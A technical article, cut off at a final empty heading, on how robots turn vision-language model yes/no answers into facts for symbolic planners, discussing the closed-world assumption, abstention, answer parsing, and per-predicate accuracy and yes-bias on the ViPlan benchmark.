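# Vision-language model yes/no answers as planner predicates, and the risks of forbidding "unknown"

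## What a symbolic planner needs and what a vision-language model supplies

Some robots plan their actions with a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described starting state to a goal. The planner works from a list of facts and can't process images, so another component has to turn camera images into facts. In several recent systems, that component is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The robot's software asks the VLM a yes/no question about the image and passes the answer to the planner as a fact.

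Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen table. The camera image shows the cup but cuts off the strip of table in front of it, where a glass may be standing. Before the planner can send the arm towards the cup, it needs a truth value for "nothing blocks the cup", which the image does not settle. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Boston Dynamics' Spot robot that asks a VLM this question. The question ends with the instruction "If you see no obstruction, answer yes. Otherwise, answer no." A model that follows this instruction literally will answer yes because no obstruction is visible, and the planner will then take the answer to mean that no obstruction exists.

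### Facts, actions and plans

A planner's vocabulary consists of predicates, which are named properties or relations such as Inside or NotBlocked. A predicate has a truth value only when particular objects fill its blanks, as in Inside(cup, box) or NotBlocked(cup). It is then called a grounded predicate. Researchers also call a grounded predicate a "fluent" if actions can change its truth value. A state is the set of grounded predicates that are true at one moment.

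This information is usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee designed for a 1998 planning competition and documented in a manual, *PDDL*, by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which lists the predicates and available actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Here is one of Zhao and colleagues' actions in shortened form. It brings an object into view of the camera on the robot's arm:

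```
(:action MoveToHandView
  :parameters   (?o - Movable)
  :precondition (and (NotBlocked ?o) (HandEmpty))
  :effect       (InHandView ?o))
```

The symbol ?o is a placeholder for an object. When ?o is the cup, the action is available only in a state that contains both NotBlocked(cup) and HandEmpty, and it adds InHandView(cup). A second action, picking up, requires InHandView(cup), an empty hand, and a cup that is on a surface and not inside a container. It adds Holding(cup) and deletes On(cup, table) and HandEmpty. If the goal is Holding(cup), the planner chains these actions into a two-step plan. Nothing moves during the search because the planner computes every later state from the written effects, so an error in the starting state carries through to all of them.

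Zhao and colleagues list four actions that move the robot towards an object. All four require NotBlocked, including the one that moves the arm camera above a cup to look inside. The truth value of NotBlocked therefore determines whether the planner can find any route to the cup, even one meant only to get a better look.

The problem file lists only what is true. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, follows the standard closed-world assumption, under which any fact not listed as true counts as false. This keeps the file short, because ten objects give ninety ordered pairs for the predicate On alone, and in an ordinary kitchen nearly all of those statements are false. The assumption is also harmless when whoever writes the file knows everything relevant, as with a puzzle or a well-kept stock database.

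In a list compiled from camera images, however, a fact can be missing either because the model classified the statement as false or because the image did not show enough to tell. Under the closed-world assumption, both cases produce the same state.

The designer's phrasing of the predicate determines whether the resulting error is overcautious or dangerous. If an action requires NotBlocked(cup) and that fact is missing, the planner treats the cup as blocked, so the robot stays away from it and the task goes undone. If an action requires the absence of Blocking(glass, cup) and that fact is missing, the planner treats the way as clear, so the arm moves and may break the glass. Zhao and colleagues use both predicates. PDDL has no built-in link between the two names, so it allows a state in which neither is true, even though that state is contradictory in English.

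### What the model computes and what it writes

A VLM outputs probabilities, which the software around it uses to produce a yes or a no. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, define a VLM as a function that takes an image and a text prompt and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or part of one. The software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Merler and colleagues always select the most probable token, so that the same image and question give the same answer.

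For a yes/no question, most of what matters sits in two of those probabilities. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, turn them into a single number by normalising:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54, "No" 0.36, and other tokens the remaining 0.10, then p is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The written answer is "Yes", as it would be if p were 0.95, so a program that reads only the word cannot distinguish the two cases.

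Azran and Keren illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical robot putting away groceries. The model assigns a 60% probability to the top shelf of the fridge being clear and 95% to the bottom shelf. Software that keeps only the yes/no answers records both shelves as clear. The planner then has no reason to prefer the bottom one, and the robot may put the milk on the top shelf, hit an object it had not seen and knock a glass jar to the floor. The example is not evidence of how often such accidents happen. The planner's search was correct for the facts it received, but the software had already discarded the probabilities that would have favoured the bottom shelf.

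### Choosing actions or reporting facts

Merler and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a VLM in planning, which they call VLM-as-planner and VLM-as-grounder. As a planner, the model receives the image, the goal and a list of possible actions, and writes the next action or a whole plan. As a grounder, it only answers questions about what is true in the image, including yes/no questions about predicates, and a symbolic planner searches for a plan.

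The best language models can now plan, which removes what was for some years the obvious argument for using a symbolic planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated PDDL tasks, all in text, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, with half an hour per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

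Other reasons for keeping the planner still hold. A classical planner produces only plans that are valid for the description it received. A language model does not guarantee this, which is why Corrêa and colleagues needed the validator. The planner also uses less computing power, often finishing within seconds on one processor core, while the large models run on clusters of graphics chips. And a person can inspect the plan, because each step is listed with the facts that permitted it. If the arm hits a glass, an engineer can look up which fact was wrong.

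Engineers used to train a separate vision model for each domain to judge whether that domain's predicates were true. With a general VLM, they can add a predicate by describing it in a sentence or two of English.

A validator checks a plan against the starting state in the problem file, but it doesn't check whether that file matches the actual kitchen. If the file contains NotBlocked(cup) and a glass is in the way, the plan still passes. The validator's guarantee therefore holds only if the facts in the file are true, and in these systems those facts come from a vision-language model's answers.

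Second, having the model report facts to a planner does not reliably work better than letting it choose the actions. Merler and colleagues compared the two approaches, called grounding and direct planning, under matched conditions with five open models. On stacking coloured blocks, where everything is in view, grounding methods solved 46% of tasks on average and direct planning methods 9%. In a simulated household, grounding methods solved 5% and direct planning methods 34%, even though the simulator gave both kinds of method information about things out of view. Merler and colleagues attribute the grounding methods' poor result largely to perception errors that accumulate when the robot sees only part of the scene.

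### Missing evidence, abstention and confidence

Partial observability means that the current images do not settle every fact the planner uses. It differs from misreading an image, and Azran and colleagues give an example of each from the household benchmark. In one image, a radio stands behind the robot's gripper, and the VLM's output wrongly has the robot holding a book, an error that a better model might avoid. In another task, the robot must bring a bowl to the sink, but the bowl is out of view in a cabinet. No model can find it in that image, so the robot has to open the cabinet. Zhao and colleagues' demonstration with Spot involves a similar case. A full cup and an empty one look the same from the front, so the robot has to bring its camera above the cup to tell whether it is empty.

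When the evidence is missing, a model can abstain, or decline to answer, for example by writing "unknown". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how training examples shape this behaviour in language models, describes it as withholding a definitive answer to a question the model cannot reliably resolve. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, gives more concrete conditions for robots. It instructs the model not to guess, and to abstain if the critical evidence is absent, blurred, too small, cropped out of the frame or behind something else. The strip of table in front of the cup is cropped out, so by this standard the model should abstain when asked "is the cup free of obstructions?"

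Whether the model can decline to answer depends on the question format. *DKPROMPT* (2024), a system that turns an action's preconditions into questions for a VLM, accepts "yes", "no" or "skip". A forced choice allows only "yes" or "no", and Zhao and colleagues' prompt explicitly forbids "unknown". A model forced to guess whether a cup is unobstructed will usually be right if it answers "yes", because most cups on most tables have nothing in front of them. But the planner then records the guess in its state exactly as it would record an observation.

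Confidence scores can also record the difference if they are calibrated, meaning that of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, as when it gives each answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. A model that gives each answer 99% confidence and gets 80% right is more accurate but overconfident. The 60% score for the top shelf is useful to a planner only if about 60% of shelves with that score are clear.

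Calibration also can't be measured when a model abstains. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) computes its calibration score only on substantive answers, because confidence and correctness have to concern the same claim. The study asked fourteen language models to report a confidence of 0 after declining to answer, and many did not comply. Two of them mostly gave figures such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. Robot software that treated such a figure as the probability that the cup is clear would badly misinterpret it.

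Doubt about the cup can therefore be lost at several points between the camera and the plan. The question may offer no way to express it, the software may keep the written answer and discard the probabilities, or the planner's state may allow only true and false. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. An "unknown" becomes false if it enters a closed-world state as a missing fact. The 60% probability behind a forced "yes" is still usable if the software reads the probabilities and the planner accepts them. What happens to doubt when the interface between model and planner has no place for it, and how much of the harm comes from that interface rather than from the model's perception errors?

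## How an image becomes a list of true and false facts

Suppose a kitchen table holds a cup, a glass, a plate and a box, and the planner has three relations between two objects: On, Inside and Blocking. Software usually turns a photograph of this scene into facts for the planner in six steps. It lists the objects, forms every grounded predicate, turns each one into a question, sends the questions to the VLM with the image, parses the replies, and writes the values into the planner's state. Uncertainty can be lost at any step, including the first three, which happen before the model receives the image.

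### Objects, predicates and questions

Many systems are given a list of objects. Merler and colleagues take it from the PDDL problem file. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) have the user give each object a name and a short description, such as "blue mop", and assume that every listed object is present at the start. The model then doesn't have to find the objects, but no question can mention an object missing from the list. If the list leaves out a glass, the model is never asked whether the glass blocks the cup, so Blocking(glass, cup) stays out of the state and counts as false, even if the glass is plainly visible in the photograph.

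The software then fills the blanks of every predicate with every suitable combination of objects. For m two-place relations and n objects, leaving out pairs of an object with itself, the number of grounded predicates is

$$m \cdot n(n-1)$$

The table and the four things on it make five objects, so three relations give 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 questions. Order matters because On(cup, plate) and On(plate, cup) are different statements. Ten objects would give 270. Restricting which types of object each relation accepts reduces the number. In the household domain of ViPlan, a benchmark by Merler and colleagues, the second object in Inside must be a container. If the box is the only container in the kitchen scene, Inside needs four questions instead of twenty, and the total falls from 60 to 44.

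Some of these questions don't affect the plan. ViPlan's hardest block-stacking tasks have six blocks and four columns, or 84 grounded predicates counted the same way. Of these, 24 are about whether one column is to the left or right of another, and no action uses them. Merler and colleagues still ask the model about them, which measures how well it tells left from right.

Each grounded predicate has to become an English question. Most systems use handwritten templates, which turn "(holding bowl)" into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The resulting question can easily differ slightly in meaning from the predicate. *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes TP-VQA, in which putting one object on another requires the robot to be near the second object. The paper's sample question for this condition is "Is there an object B in the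 image?" If object B is a table visible on the far side of the room, the correct answer is "yes", which makes "near" true even though the robot is not near the table. A better model would give the same answer, because the fault is in the question.

In *S3E*, Azran, Goshen and colleagues automate the translation with a language model, so nobody has to write templates for a new domain. They report that the translation step significantly improves accuracy. They also separate uncertainty about what the scene contains from uncertainty about whether the predicate applies to a clearly visible scene. For example, whether a plate with its rim against a box is "next to" it depends on what the designer meant. They reduce the second kind of uncertainty by adding plain-language instructions and arranging the workspace to avoid ambiguous cases, but neither remedy helps when the evidence is out of view.

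### Sending the questions and reading the replies

The simplest method is to ask one question per call. Merler and colleagues send the image with a single question and tell the model to answer "ONLY with Yes or No". Sixty questions then require sixty calls, so other systems send them in batches. *DKPROMPT* joins its questions with semicolons and requires the answers in the same order, as in "yes;no;skip". If the model returns two answers to three questions, the software cannot determine which one is missing. Athalye and colleagues avoid that problem by having the model repeat each predicate beside its value. They put all the predicates into one query for speed, and acknowledge that separate queries would probably give more accurate labels.

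A parser has to convert the model's text reply to true or false. This is easy when the model writes exactly "Yes" or "No". When it hedges or returns nothing, the result depends on a line of code that few people will look at. The table below applies three simple parsing rules, made up for illustration, to four replies.

| Reply | True if it contains "yes" | True if it starts with "yes" | True unless it contains "no" |
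|---|---|---|---|
| Probably yes, but the box hides part of it | true | false | true |
| Unknown | false | false | false |
| Unclear | false | false | true |
| (empty reply) | false | false | true |

The third rule treats "unknown" and "unclear" differently only because "unknown" contains the letters "no". All three rules handle well-formed answers correctly, so a test on clean replies would not reveal the difference. As with missing facts, a default of false makes the robot too cautious when the predicate is NotBlocked(cup) and not cautious enough when it is Blocking(glass, cup).

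Asking the model to reason first doesn't preserve its uncertainty either. In some runs, Merler and colleagues have the model write an explanation in one pair of tags and "Yes" or "No" in another. Even if the model writes that it can see very little of the cup, the planner receives only the word in the answer tags.

Constrained decoding, which many model providers now offer as "structured output", prevents malformed replies. As the model writes each token, the software blocks every token that would break a given format, so the text always parses. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses it to keep invented object names and ill-formed predicates out of the planner's state. But if the format allows only "yes" and "no", constrained decoding forces a choice between them. A model that gives "unknown" a probability of 0.8 will still produce one of the two permitted words, and its output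 will look like any other answer.

### How much to check, and when

Because a robot changes the scene as it works, S3E reads every fact again after each action. In one of its demonstrations, a robot arm works at a table with four objects and two coloured areas. The state has thirteen grounded predicates, each printed as True or False: eight for whether each object is in the blue or the white area, four for whether the arm is holding each object, and one for whether the gripper is empty. After the arm picks up a spray bottle from the blue area, only three values change: the bottle is no longer in the blue area, the arm is holding it, and the gripper is no longer empty.

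Reading everything lets the software detect changes that nobody planned. If a cereal box slips from the gripper and lands on the wrong table, the next reading can show where it is, and the planner can send the arm back for it. But a ten-step plan for the kitchen scene, with its 60 predicates, would need 660 answers, counting the reading before the first step. Merler and colleagues object that the method does not scale for this reason. They also point out that the S3E work does not measure how often plans succeed with the estimated states, which is hard to predict from accuracy alone. Azran, Goshen and colleagues report a precision above 90% in their robot experiments. Precision normally means the share of facts labelled true that are true, so it does not count true facts that the model missed.

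TP-VQA checks far fewer facts, covering only an action's preconditions before the action and only its effects afterwards. If the preconditions fail, the software corrects the state and calls the planner again. If the effects fail, the robot repeats the action. Zhang and colleagues found that the model, an early one called ViLBERT, often contradicted itself. After the robot picked up an apple, the model might answer "yes" both when asked if the apple was on the table and when asked if it was in the robot's hand. They therefore have the robot replan or repeat the action only if most of the listed conditions fail. Read literally, this majority rule also discards correct answers. For example, placing a plate on a table has two preconditions, that the plate is in the robot's hand and that the table is near. If the plate has fallen and the model correctly reports an empty hand, only one of the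 two conditions fails, which is not a majority, so the robot goes ahead without the plate.

In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across the three household tasks, the model correctly answered questions about an action's specific effects, such as "Is the plate clean?", 79%, 60% and 71% of the time. It correctly answered the general question "Was the action successful?" 45%, 30% and 47% of the time. Two comparison systems that used such general questions completed fewer tasks than a planner with no camera. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's wrong answers, which led robots into failures that a planner with no camera would have avoided. Most of the test images came from an image generator, and current models are far better than ViLBERT, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison shows that adding a visual check can make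 a planner worse.

*DKPROMPT*, from largely the same research group, keeps the checks before and after each action but replans in both cases. For taking a cup out of a cabinet, it asks the VLM whether the cup is in view, whether it is inside the cabinet, and whether the cabinet is open. These questions cover only predicates that a camera can show, which are one of three groups. For predicates the robot could learn from other sensors, such as whether its hand is empty, the simulator supplies the true values. The third group contains predicates that the system treats as imperceptible, including whether a container is filled and whether an appliance is switched on, and the software assumes that these are always true.

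That assumption conflicts with the test environment. In the simulator, the robot fails to turn on a switch one time in ten, and one filling attempt in twenty leaves the container partly empty. The planner's state still records the appliance as on and the container as full. The VLM can't correct these errors because the software never queries it about either fact.

DKPROMPT with GPT-4 attempted five household tasks about twenty times each and completed 66.5% of the trials. The rate was 53.0% when it checked only effects and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions, so each kind of check seems to catch failures that the other misses. Asking general questions about whether an action was possible and whether it had worked gave 54.0%. With about a hundred trials per method, these gaps could partly be chance. A VLM that planned by itself completed only 2.2%, but Merler and colleagues note that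 this comparison was uneven, because DKPROMPT could revise its plan during the task and the VLM had to commit to one at the start.

Checking only the current action's conditions leaves the rest of the state to grow old. Suppose the arm lifts the cup and its elbow knocks the glass onto its side in front of the box. Every effect of "pick up the cup" holds, so the check passes, and the state still describes an upright glass in its old place. ViPlan's question loop combines the full reading and the narrow check to limit this problem:

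1. The model answers a question about every grounded predicate, and the planner makes a plan from the result.
2. Before each action, the model answers questions about its preconditions.
3. After the action, the model answers questions about its effects.
4. If any answer differs from what the action's PDDL description requires, the software discards the state, reads every predicate again and makes a new plan.

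Merler and colleagues cite a knocked-over bowl as a reason for the complete re-reading in the fourth step. But the re-reading happens only after a mismatch, so the knocked-over glass would still go unnoticed until it interfered with a later action.

### ViPlan's tasks and models

ViPlan is the main public benchmark for this kind of system, and its results depend on some of its design choices. It has two domains, each with 25 simple, 25 medium and 25 hard tasks. In the first, ViPlan-Blocksworld, the robot rearranges coloured blocks in columns, and a photorealistic renderer produces the images. Simple tasks have three blocks and take three to five moves, while hard tasks have six blocks and take eight to fifteen. Everything relevant is in view, and the blocks differ only in colour.

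The second domain, ViPlan-Household, runs in the home simulator iGibson 2.0, with tasks such as sorting books, closing windows and putting away groceries. It has seven actions and six predicates: reachable, holding, open, on top of, next to, and inside. The simulator jumps straight to an end state of the chosen action, without simulating the arm and wheel movements. It samples the objects' positions at random, which sometimes makes an action fail. When a room contains two identical objects, the image shows labelled boxes around them, such as "book_1" and "book_2", so the model can tell which one the question refers to.

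In this domain, Merler and colleagues asked the model only about predicates visible from the robot's current position. The rest keep their previous values or come from the simulator's records, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. The model therefore rarely has to answer a question about something entirely out of sight, and the benchmark mostly measures how well models read partial or ambiguous views. Merler and colleagues limited the questions this way because a robot that had to find everything for itself would need to explore a great deal, and because PDDL does not easily accommodate unobserved predicates.

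They first screened 21 open models and then ran the full benchmark on the five that did best: InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Three OpenAI models served as a reference, the newest being the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The grounding method has four variants. The basic one asks for a bare yes or no, and another asks for reasoning first. The other two add a memory to each of these, so that after a failed action the model also sees its earlier answers and a warning that at least one was very likely wrong. Each task ran only once per model and method, so small differences between variants mean little.

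### Writing the whole state at once

Some systems skip the individual questions and have the model write the starting state all at once. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan* (2025) describes the general approach, in which a language model acts as a "formalizer" and writes PDDL for a solver. Hao, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulation to Rules*, extend this to the domain file, so that two VLMs together also write the action descriptions. *Domain-Conditioned Scene Graphs for State-Grounded Task Planning* (2025) presents an intermediate method that detects the relevant objects, links them in a graph whose edges are predicates such as "on", and converts the graph to PDDL.

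SYMBOLIZER is the most thoroughly tested of these systems. It needs only the names and argument types of the predicates, a few worked examples, and a simulator that shows which states the robot's skills would lead to. It does not need a description of the actions. The model first lists the objects in the image. It then lists the predicates that hold, and it can fill each argument only with an object of the right type from its own list, so the facts are always well formed. Azirar and colleagues conclude that only perception errors remain on ViPlan, but these include objects the model missed in the first step, which cannot appear in any later fact.

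A well-formed list can still be wrong. Azirar and colleagues score each list by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model lists false facts or omits true ones. On photographs of real blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.0. In a simulated kitchen with smaller and more varied objects, it scored 0.85, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.70.

Having a model write the whole state at once relies more heavily on the closed-world assumption, which treats any unlisted fact as false. A system that asks 60 questions gets 60 answers, and a "no" at least shows that the model evaluated the statement. When a model writes only a list of true facts, Blocking(glass, cup) may be missing because the model judged it false or because it stopped a line too early. Azirar and colleagues define a state in which every fact has a probability, but they restrict the probabilities to 0 and 1 in their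 experiments and leave the rest to future work.

On ViPlan's block tasks, with Flash Lite in both systems, SYMBOLIZER solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the simple, medium and hard tasks, while ViPlan's yes/no loop solved 80%, 20% and 0%. SYMBOLIZER also has worked examples and a different search method, so the format of the answers may not explain the whole gap. On the household tasks, SYMBOLIZER solved 92%, 88% and 40%, but the model received the starting state as a written description instead of an image, so those results are little evidence of how well it reads facts from a photograph.

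When the model writes a faulty file, the planner can return an error message and the software can ask the model for a correction. An earlier pipeline, which Azirar and colleagues use for comparison, allows two such retries. In its published results with GPT-4 on stacking blocks, the retries raised the share of tasks with a successful plan from 36% to 40%, while the F1 score of the facts fell from 0.79 to 0.74. Azirar and colleagues explain that the model does not look at the scene again when it corrects the file, so the retries favour a file the planner can solve over one that is true. This kind of error message shows only that the planner found no plan, not that a glass is in the way, and deleting a correct fact about the glass may be enough for the planner to find one.

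### Predicates learned from demonstrations

All of these systems need someone to choose the predicates. Athalye and colleagues have a VLM propose them from fewer than fifteen demonstrations of a person doing a task. They prompt it to include at least one synonym and one antonym of each proposal, so "cooked" may be accompanied by "grilled" and "uncooked". The VLM then labels every proposed predicate in every image, and an optimisation procedure keeps a small set that makes planning efficient. Using these predicates and the actions learned from them, a Spot robot solved two long tasks in rooms and with objects that differed from those in the demonstrations. In a related system, a learned predicate can be a short program that queries a VLM, for instance about whether a coffee jug is inside the machine.

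Learning from several demonstrations gives some protection against wrong labels. Athalye and colleagues accept a precondition if it was true in at least 80% of the recorded examples of an action, so a single wrong label does not remove it. They also discard any learned action that is based on less than 5% of the examples of a skill. During training, they prompt the model a second time to check its own labels. The robot lacks these protections when it is operating, because it plans from one set of labels for the current scene, without the second check.

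### What happens to an answer of "unknown"

Athalye and colleagues prompt the model to output "Unknown" if the objects are not in the scene or if it cannot determine the value. The software then treats "unknown" as "false". In a sample reply in their paper, the model labels both available(robot) and busy(robot) as unknown, with the explanation that picking up a bun gives no information about either. Both become false, so the planner's state describes a robot that is neither available nor busy. Asking for antonyms makes such pairs common, and this contradiction occurs whenever the model answers "unknown" for both predicates in a pair.

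*DKPROMPT* keeps the old value when the model answers "skip", on the optimistic grounds that things rarely go wrong, so a fact the planner predicts is probably true. This seems reasonable before an action, because the old value may come from an earlier and better view. After an action, however, the old value is the planner's own prediction. In DKPROMPT's simulator, one in ten attempts to put an object into a container leaves the object on the floor nearby. If the model cannot see into the cabinet and skips the question "Is cup inside cabinet?", the state still lists the cup as inside. The software has then assumed that the action succeeded, which is what the check was supposed to test.

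A planner that accepts probabilities has a third option. Azran and colleagues, in their work on probabilistic grounding, convert a "null" answer to a probability of 0.5 for that one image. When the software combines this value with its existing probability for the fact, the existing probability doesn't change. So if a robot has just put a cup into a dark cabinet and the model answers "null" when asked whether the cup is there, one system records that the cup is there, another records that it isn't, and the third keeps the probability it had before the question.

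The six systems that put individual predicates or whole states to a model, and store only true and false, compare as follows.

| System | What the model reports on | When | Answers it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3E, Azran, Goshen and colleagues | Every grounded predicate | At every step | True, false |
| TP-VQA, Zhang and colleagues | Preconditions and effects of the current action | Before and after each action | Yes, no |
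| *DKPROMPT* | Those preconditions and effects that a camera can show | Before and after each action | Yes, no, skip (old value stays) |
| ViPlan, Merler and colleagues | Every visible predicate, then preconditions and effects | At the start, around each action, and in full after a mismatch | Yes, no |
| SYMBOLIZER, Azirar and colleagues | A list of the facts that hold | When it reads a state | Listed (true) or omitted (false) |
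| Athalye and colleagues | Every learned visual predicate, in one batch | At the start, and again if the robot replans | True, false, unknown (stored as false) |

DKPROMPT's experiments can't establish that allowing "skip" improves the success rate. DKPROMPT did best in its own tests, but every prompt included the instruction that allows "skip". The experiments varied the model, the wording of the questions and the choice between preconditions and effects.

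## How well models judge on, inside and blocking

On(cup, plate), Inside(cup, box) and Blocking(glass, cup) have the same form in a planner's state, but some are harder to judge from a photograph than others. Whether they are true depends on contact, depth or the robot's next movement, and a photograph taken from one position may show little of that.

### What the three relations mean

A cup is "on" a plate if it touches the plate and the plate carries its weight. The contact is usually a thin line that the plate's rim or another object often hides. In an image, a cup standing on the table just behind the plate can overlap the plate's outline much as a cup on the plate would. Everyday English also allows indirect support, so a cup on a saucer on a table is "on the table". In ViPlan's block world, a block is on only the block directly beneath it. A model that follows everyday usage and says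 a block is on every block below it gives the planner false facts.

Judging "inside" requires depth information, because a cup in front of an open box can appear within the box's outline. It also requires a rule for partial containment. Most people would say a ladle is in a pot even if half of it sticks out, but a robot can't rely on that answer if its next action is to put the lid on. A designer could require more than half of the object's volume to be within the container, but the question "Is the ladle inside the pot?" doesn't include that rule, and the volume is hard to estimate from one view.

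Whether one object blocks another depends on the robot's position, the reach and shape of its arm, and the intended action. A glass in front of a cup blocks an arm that reaches in low from the front, but not a gripper that comes down from above, an arm on the other side of the table, or a camera that only needs to look into the cup. The full predicate would have to include all of these details. If the question names only the glass and the cup, the model has to guess the rest.

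*Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025) introduces UNOBench, a benchmark of objects piled in bins, in which one object obstructs another if it does so as seen from the camera. The benchmark leaves out how badly an obstruction would hinder a grasp, because that depends on the application. The camera-based definition suits a gripper that approaches along the camera's line of sight. If the arm comes from another direction, the objects that hide the target from the camera can differ from those in the arm's way.

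### Accuracy by predicate in ViPlan

Merler and colleagues compared the models' yes/no answers with the true state and reported the accuracy for each predicate. The table below gives these accuracies as percentages for block tasks of medium difficulty, from runs in which the model gave an explanation before each answer. "Clear" means that a block is at the top of its column.

| Model | leftOf | rightOf | on | clear |
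|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99 | 100 | 83 | 80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 96 | 98 | 84 | 41 |

The stronger models make few mistakes on "left", "right" and "on". Most models find "clear" harder, though the two InternVL models do not. Merler and colleagues point out that "clear" depends on several other facts, since a block is clear only if no other block is on it. A program could therefore work out "clear" from the answers about "on", which would keep the two consistent but carry over any mistakes. ViPlan has no predicate for blocking, so its results don't measure that relation directly. Its closest predicate to "not blocked" is "clear".

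The household results are much worse. These percentages are for medium tasks where the models answered only yes or no, sorted by the score for "next to".

| Model | holding | inside | on top of | next to | open | reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 95 | 88 | 93 | 81 | 51 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 64 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86 | 95 | 94 | 63 | 54 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 90 | 83 | 88 | 55 | 48 | 55 |
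| InternVL3 78B | 86 | 87 | 83 | 48 | 37 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 86 | 78 | 64 | 30 | 68 | 68 |

Scores for "inside" range from 78% to 95% here, and from 56% to 82% for the same six models on simple tasks. Scores for "next to", "open" and "reachable" stay below 90% for every model in the benchmark, often far below. Merler and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because how near an object must be to count as "next to" or "reachable" is open to interpretation. "Holding" and "inside" have clearer definitions and higher scores.

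Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for errors on "open". In one failed run, the model concluded that an open window was closed, explaining that the panes were aligned with the frame and that it saw no gap. The robot then tried to open the window, and the simulator rejected the action.

The household percentages also come from different questions for each model, because each answered whatever came up in its own run. When the simulator rejects an action, the scene stays the same, and a model that always picks its most probable answer will repeat its mistake if the software asks again. One misread image can therefore count several times. This makes small differences between models unreliable and may partly explain why scores for inside are lower on simple tasks than on medium ones.

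### Models that favour yes or no

In the household table, the models' ranking on "next to" is almost the exact reverse of their ranking on "reachable". A general bias towards one answer could cause this. If most "next to" statements in these scenes are false and most "reachable" statements are true, a model that tends to answer "no" will score well on "next to" and badly on "reachable", regardless of its visual ability.

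Merler and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions with a correct answer of "yes" and those with a correct answer of "no", but they left the figures out of the paper. They report only that some models, such as Molmo and the AyaVision family, are strongly biased towards "yes", while others, such as DeepSeek-VL2, tend to answer "no" every time.

Overall accuracy can hide such a bias because most grounded predicates are false. Take the kitchen scene with its 44 questions. The cup, glass, plate and box all stand on the table, and the glass blocks the cup, so five statements are true and 39 are false. Here are three imaginary models with the same accuracy:

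| Model | "Yes" to the 5 true statements | "Yes" to the 39 false statements | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 39/44 = 89% | 50% |
| Makes both kinds of error | 3 | 3 | 39/44 = 89% | 76% |
| Favours "yes" | 5 | 5 | 39/44 = 89% | 94% |

A program that answered "no" to every question without opening the image could match the first row. It would describe a kitchen where nothing is on the table and nothing blocks anything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, so this program would score only 50% on it.

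The same arithmetic applies to ViPlan. A hard block task has six blocks and therefore 30 possible statements of the form "x is on y", of which at most five can be true. If all 30 are checked, always answering "no" would be right at least 83% of the time. Gemma-3 27B scored 84% for "on" in the hard tasks, which is close to that baseline. DeepSeek-VL2, which tends to answer "no", got 88% to 91% of the block questions right with bare answers but solved none of the 75 tasks. Some models without a reported bias also solved none at similar or higher accuracy, so the bias may not be the only cause.

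As with missing facts, whether a bias makes the robot overcautious or dangerous depends on how the designer phrased the predicate. A quick check is to ask both "Is the glass blocking the cup?" and "Is the glass out of the cup's way?" about the same image. If the model gives the same answer to both, its answers contradict each other.

Researchers first studied yes-bias with simpler questions about whether an object was in the image. The best-known test is POPE, from 2023, whose hardest questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) gives average POPE accuracies of 81% for the older LLaVA-v1.5, 88% for InternVL3, 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Newer models mostly, but not always, score higher. A good POPE score is also weak evidence that a model judges relations well, since it can recognise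 the cup and the plate and still misjudge whether they touch.

One likely source of yes-bias is the training data. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, trace it to a widely used training set whose questions mostly have affirmative answers. They built 30,000 training pairs, each with a correct answer and a similar but wrong one, and used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" among the binary questions. Models trained on these pairs answered "yes" less readily. The wrong answers may have contributed to this along with the balance, but the result suggests that training can at least reduce the bias.

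### Contact and depth in newer tests

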